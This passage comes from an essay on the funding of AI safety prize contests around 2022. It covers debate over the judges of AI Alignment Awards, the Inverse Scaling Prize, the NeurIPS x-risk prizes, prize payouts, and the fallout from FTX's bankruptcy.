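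A second commenter, identified by a later contributor to the discussion as Sam Bowman, agreed. Bowman was a language model researcher who was then helping to run another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. He worried that the combination of a large sum, subjective criteria and judges from a small and insular group would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He thought the judging would probably be fair and the contest might produce good work, but he expected the damage to the field's reputation to cancel out a significant part of the benefit.

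The organisers replied that they had chosen the judges for their knowledge of the two problems, which very few people had studied seriously. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Nate Soares, another judge, had led a foundational paper on the shutdown problem. The organisers accepted that well-known professors would have looked more impressive, but said they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. Several machine learning researchers had commented on the plans before the launch without calling them extremely weird. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better in general, but said nobody had yet defined the two problems clearly enough for precise scoring.

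Jan was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in Jan's laboratory would react badly to the panel if they answered honestly. There is no sign that anyone checked this, though it would have been easy. The organisers could have shown the announcement to a few dozen researchers with no link to AI safety, perhaps with a different panel for half of them, and asked what they thought.

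Another commenter, who had written several papers on how to keep AI systems under human control, wondered how Soares and John Wentworth, a third judge, would treat a more modest proposal, because the commenter associated both with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution. More famous judges would not necessarily solve this problem. The commenter also considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved, and listed papers with mathematical proofs that people on the forums ignored. The organisers, by contrast, knew of only a handful of serious attempts. An early version of the rules promised that judges would not see entrants' names, but anonymity can't protect an entrant whose whole approach the judges reject.

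AI Alignment Awards reported receiving 118 entries. Seven won final prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000, far below the headline figure of $100,000, and five more received $1,000 each. The payments must have totalled between $51,000 and $106,000, or roughly $430 to $900 per entry. That is about the same as for the paper prizes at the NeurIPS workshop, but an entrant could write 500 words in a weekend. For a newcomer with an idea and no laboratory, the contest offered a much better return on effort than a workshop paper.

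### How the Inverse Scaling Prize differed

Bowman admitted that his own contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, raised some of the same concerns. It was for tasks that larger language models perform worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. He gave three reasons why it should look less suspicious: the organisers could partly measure whether an entry met the criteria, the panel was larger and more varied, and reviewers from outside the panel also assessed the entries. He said these differences reduced the problem "at least partially".

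The first of these safeguards, measurable criteria, is possible only for some subjects. Anyone can run several models on a task and see whether the larger ones do worse, but there is no such test of whether an essay has made progress on the shutdown problem. A funder that insists on measurable criteria will therefore tend to pay for work on problems that are already well defined, which are not always the most important ones. A funder can use outside reviewers for any subject, though they would need to know enough about it to judge the entries.

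The Trojan Detection Challenge does well by Bowman's standards because a server scored the entries. The best-paper awards at NeurIPS were more open to suspicion. The x-risk prizes were the most open to it, because they combined an unusually large sum with a vague criterion ("adequately explain"), and CAIS does not appear to have published the winners. Outsiders can't check whether the judges favoured people they knew. Publishing the names, the sums and a few sentences on each decision would have taken very little effort.

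Many established researchers still took part in the 2022 events. The workshop's winners included people from DeepMind, Berkeley, Oxford and ETH Zurich, and university groups with long records in security competed to find Trojans. This is some evidence against Jan's and Bowman's fears. But many of the winners already worked on safety or closely related problems, while Jan and Bowman were worried about researchers who would see the prizes and stay away.

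### What the recipients said

Recipients have said much less about the money than critics have. Pleskov of Exness was the most open, calling the prize "a strong motivator". Hou, the Santa Clara student, wrote that the award encouraged her. The University of Oxford published a short notice about its team's award that described the research and named the authors but didn't mention the money, the funder or existential risk. A computer science department would probably announce any best-paper award in the same way, so the notice suggests that the department valued the award as an ordinary academic honour, not that it was embarrassed.

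These statements are weak evidence about motives. Exness and AE Studio were promoting their businesses, and the Markkula Center was celebrating a student. Entrants have little reason to say they did it for the money, and those who would have done the work anyway may let the funder believe the prize prompted it. Wybitul's request for travel money is more informative because it lists what the trip cost and who paid, but it was also an appeal for a grant.

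### After FTX collapsed

The collapse of FTX caused more open unease, mostly about unpaid promises and the risk of having to return money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. The two prize grants the fund listed that month, for the Trojan competition and ECCV, came to $80,000, about 0.06 percent of that spending.

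People who had been writing essays for the AI Worldview Prize were among those left without a prize to win. Beckstead, who had left the fund and was writing in a personal capacity, said he was "very sad about the disruption". Open Philanthropy warned that its replacement contest would have less prize money, different judges and different rules for choosing winners, but thought people could easily adapt their essays for it.

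Delaney later described prizes as "pull funding", because the funder pays only after the work has succeeded. The funder avoids paying for failures, but entrants go unpaid if the funder disappears while they are still working. A grant recipient might at least have received the first instalment. A funder can reduce this risk by handing the prize money to a university or another independent body before the contest opens.

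Organisations that had already received money from FTX worried instead about having to return it. In a US bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can try to recover certain payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. *The New York Times* found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million in grants and investments to over 70 organisations connected with AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a report written the month after the bankruptcy, warned that recipients might have to return much of it, and people at some of the organisations spoke anonymously about their concerns.

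After going bankrupt, FTX did pursue money given to charities. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return the roughly $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022, according to commenters on *Habryka's Quick Takes*. Bloomberg Law reports that in October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to find out about its payments to CAIS and any contracts between them. FTX was not yet demanding repayment, and the outcome of the request is unclear.

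No claim against a prize winner has come to light. Recovering $5,000 from each of ten teams in several countries would hardly have been worth the legal fees, and the law gives some protection to people who receive such money indirectly, in good faith and in return for something of value. The winners of the Trojan competition were at even less risk, because Open Philanthropy seems to have paid them. CAIS was at much greater risk, because the $80,000 for the two sets of prizes was only about 1 percent of what FTX had sent it.

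### Whose voices are missing

Nearly everyone quoted here won something, helped run a contest or already had strong opinions about effective altruism. Most who wrote papers for the NeurIPS workshop or entered the Trojan competitions won nothing, and very few of them have described the experience in public. Suri's account of the 2023 competition is an exception.

The winners of the x-risk prizes would be especially useful to interview, because they could say whether writing the analysis changed their minds or whether they wrote what they thought the judges wanted. Authors from other fields who saw the requirement and decided not to submit could say whether the subject, the money or just the extra work put them off. They would be hard to find now, but the organisers of a future workshop could add a few questions to the submission form and send the same questions to authors at a neighbouring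 workshop.

Researchers who work on present harms are also missing, apart from a few prominent critics. A doctoral student who studies biased algorithms might have resented the prizes, ignored them, or applied with two pages on existential risk. Travel-grant recipients are nearly absent too. Wybitul was able to attend the conference, and there is no comparable account from authors who were refused help and stayed at home.
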